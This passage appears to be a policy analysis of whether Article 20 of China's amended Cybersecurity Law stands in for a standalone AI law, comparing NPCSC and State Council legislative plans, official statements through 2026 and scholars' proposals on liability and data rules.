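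The first account is right. In the bilingual text NPC Observer published, AI is in the unnumbered paragraph at the end of Category I, and Category III doesn't mention it. The 2025 newsletter was summarising the committee's report, so the mistake may have been the committee's. Someone may have been thinking of the previous plan. "Research project" also fairly described how far the work had got, whatever the plan called it.

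The wording of the paragraph matters more than its category. It provides for the NPCSC to "formulate, modify, repeal, or interpret" laws where necessary for certain goals, including the healthy development of AI. Either a new AI law or an extra article in the Cybersecurity Law would fit this description. NPC Observer warned in 2023 that the wording gave AI legislation priority without guaranteeing that the NPCSC would consider an AI law. The legislature could therefore end its term with nothing on AI except Article 20 and still say that it had followed the plan.

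Still, a similar paragraph in the previous plan led to a fair number of laws on defence and national security. The current plan no longer lists a law on Antarctica as a named project, but the committee in charge told delegates that the paragraph's phrase about foreign-related laws still covered it. The bill is now before the NPCSC, which has scheduled it for further deliberation in its 2026 legislative plan.

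The annual plans show more clearly how the AI law has fared. The State Council publishes its own plan, so there are two series to compare:

| Year | State Council | NPCSC |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Plan lists a draft AI law | Five-year plan mentions AI at the end of Category I |
| 2024 | Plan lists a draft AI law as in preparation | Annual plan calls for research on AI legislation, alongside the backup projects |
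| 2025 | Plan refers to "legislative work" on AI but lists no draft law | Work report promises research on AI legislation |
| 2026 | Plan promises faster "comprehensive legislation" but lists no draft law | Annual plan calls for research and drafting, at the end of the backup projects |

The NPCSC's own plans for AI legislation have changed little since 2024. That year's plan listed AI after 23 named backup projects, which NPC Observer (2024) described as bills that would most likely pass eventually but probably not come up that year. The 2026 plan lists AI after 22 named bills, together with taxation, online abuse and support for agriculture. Under the plan, the responsible bodies are to continue research and drafting, and the NPCSC can schedule a review as circumstances allow.

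A subject can move up from this position, as finance has. The 2024 plan mentioned a comprehensive law on finance in the same sentence as AI. Two years later, the Finance Law is at the top of the list of bills due for a first reading, while AI remains in the same position.

The Council of Chairpersons approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, eight weeks after the NPCSC adopted Article 20, and revised it on 20 April 2026. The legislature's leaders could have taken AI off the list on either occasion if they had thought the article was enough. In May, NPC Observer told subscribers that it expected to cover the plan, which it has added to its archive.

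### The case for replacement

The day after the vote, Caixin described the amendment as part of a "strategic shift" away from a single AI law, which had stalled, and towards a more flexible framework with rules for particular sectors.

The State Council's plans are the main evidence for this. *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (Wininger, 2024) confirms that the government was preparing to submit a draft AI law that year. The entries for 2023 and 2025 rest on the AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's article. If the timeline is right, the government listed an AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans, replaced it with a vaguer phrase in 2025, and AI was added to an existing statute a few months later. An observer in October 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the plan had changed.

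There is also a possible precedent. The legislature's current five-year plan left out a law on "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. NPC Observer guessed that the leadership might have chosen to cover the subject in several other laws instead, because a dedicated law would attract unwanted attention abroad.

The order of events weakens Caixin's case. According to Caixin's timeline, the State Council changed its wording before September 2025, when the Cybersecurity Law bill still had no AI article. The government therefore can't have dropped the draft AI law on the grounds that Article 20 had already made it unnecessary. More likely, the separate law wasn't ready, and the legislature took the chance to add something about AI to a bill that was about to pass.

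Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer whose views Caixin summarises, similarly thinks that adding AI provisions to existing laws is more practical because a comprehensive law isn't ready yet. That is a reason to start with existing laws, but it doesn't settle whether a comprehensive one should follow.

The legislature was also treating the AI law and the Cybersecurity Law amendment as separate projects well before the AI article appeared. In its March 2025 work report, which Wei (2025) excerpts in *March 2025*, the NPCSC listed the amendment among that year's bills. It listed AI separately as a subject for research, along with subjects such as autonomous driving and big data. The science ministry led the work on the AI law, while the cyberspace office and the Legislative Affairs Commission drafted the amendment.

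### The case against replacement

The simplest argument against treating Article 20 as a replacement for a standalone AI law is that it doesn't do what people wanted from one. It omits privacy, liability for harm and state secrets, which agencies and delegates had raised, and its clause on AI ethics is not binding.

Official statements since the amendment also suggest that the article does not take the place of a standalone AI law. In March 2026, the NPCSC's chairman, Zhao (2026), promised in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". In summarizing the past year, Zhao credited the revised Cybersecurity Law with stronger legal accountability and better protection of data and personal information, but did not mention AI. The summary is only one sentence long, so the omission isn't strong evidence, but it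 would be odd if the legislature believed that it had just settled the question of AI.

Other officials spoke of AI legislation as unfinished that month. The justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on laws for AI and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPCSC, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a new challenge for China and a difficult problem for the world.

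However, a promise of "research" doesn't mean that a law is close. In 2025, delegates proposed a law on the low-altitude economy, and the regulators agreed in principle but suggested that a comprehensive statute would be premature. The committee then recommended that the agencies "strengthen research", advice that Wei calls formulaic. The March statements on AI use almost the same words, so they provide little evidence that the project is advancing, though they are good evidence that it still exists.

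The State Council's plan for 2026 goes further. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reports that it came out on 11 May, the same day as the NPCSC's. In the preface, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarises the passage similarly. The State Council also promises better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI.

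But the promise appears only in the plan's preface. An AI law isn't among the 14 draft laws the State Council planned to submit to the NPCSC in 2026, or among the 28 others it was preparing. The plan names a drafting agency for each of the 14 but none for an AI law. In 2024, the AI law was among the drafts in preparation. So the government now uses stronger language about AI legislation than it did in 2025, but the law's formal position is weaker than it was in 2024.

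The clearest statement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, who helps run the department for innovation and high technology at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. According to Caixin, Wang said China would draw on its experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法). Wang said the legislation would form the main structure of China's AI law, with further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. Caixin added that China still had no unified national law on AI.

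Wang's promise of foundational legislation is hard to reconcile with Caixin's suggestion a year earlier that the government was moving away from a comprehensive law. A government that had settled for Article 20 would have little reason to make that promise twelve months later. However, the planning agency can't pass a law itself, and Caixin reports no date or draft. The Chinese word for "legislation" can also refer to lawmaking in general, so Wang did not strictly commit the government to a single statute called the AI Law.

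### A first step?

A third reading is that Article 20 is a first step towards more detailed rules and perhaps a full law. Zhi Zhenfeng and another legal scholar, Dai Xin of Peking University, described China's general approach this way in July 2026. In interview excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they explain that China first makes targeted rules for specific problems and moves towards a comprehensive law once the conditions are in place.

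The scholars mainly argue that AI poses very different risks in different industries, so a comprehensive law written too early would be too general to be useful. Court cases, local laws and pilot programmes can first show what works. The drawback is that companies and courts have to rely on scattered rules in the meantime, and the scholars acknowledge gaps in the rules on data, intellectual property and liability.

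This reading fits the official record better than the other two. It explains how the government could take the AI law off its list of drafts, support an article in another statute and still promise comprehensive legislation. Both the State Council's plan and Wang's statement combine a comprehensive law with narrower rules, as the two scholars recommend.

A standalone AI law isn't necessarily on its way. Article 20 doesn't tell any agency to write further rules. If agencies and courts keep filling the gaps one by one, a single law may seem less urgent each year. The resulting patchwork, with Article 20 as one small part, could then take the law's place without anyone having decided that it should.

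### What a full law would add

A group of Chinese legal scholars published a complete draft of a standalone AI law in 2024, with definitions, rights for users, duties for developers and providers, and a chapter on legal liability. Another proposal, which Caixin reported on, came from Zhejiang University in October 2026. These proposals have no official standing, but they show how much more legal scholars expect from an AI law than Article 20 provides.

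Zhi and Dai's priorities for the next three to five years include some of the same topics. They want the law to separate the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users, and to make clear who pays when something goes wrong. They also want rules on the lawful use of training data, who owns data and how to share the benefits from it. They would set firm safety limits while still allowing experiments.

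A standalone AI law would probably make the most practical difference on liability. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidance, the injured person generally has to prove fault, which can be very hard without access to a company's models or records. An AI law could reverse the burden of proof for some systems or make companies liable without fault, neither of which Article 20 does.

The current legislature would have to move quickly to pass such a law before its term ends in 2028. At the last term's average pace of ten months for three readings, an AI bill would need its first reading by about the spring of 2027. The NPCSC's leaders approved the 2024 and 2026 legislative plans in principle the December before, and the plans came out in May. If the 2027 plan follows the same timetable and AI is still at the end of the backup projects, this legislature will probably leave the law to the next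 one.
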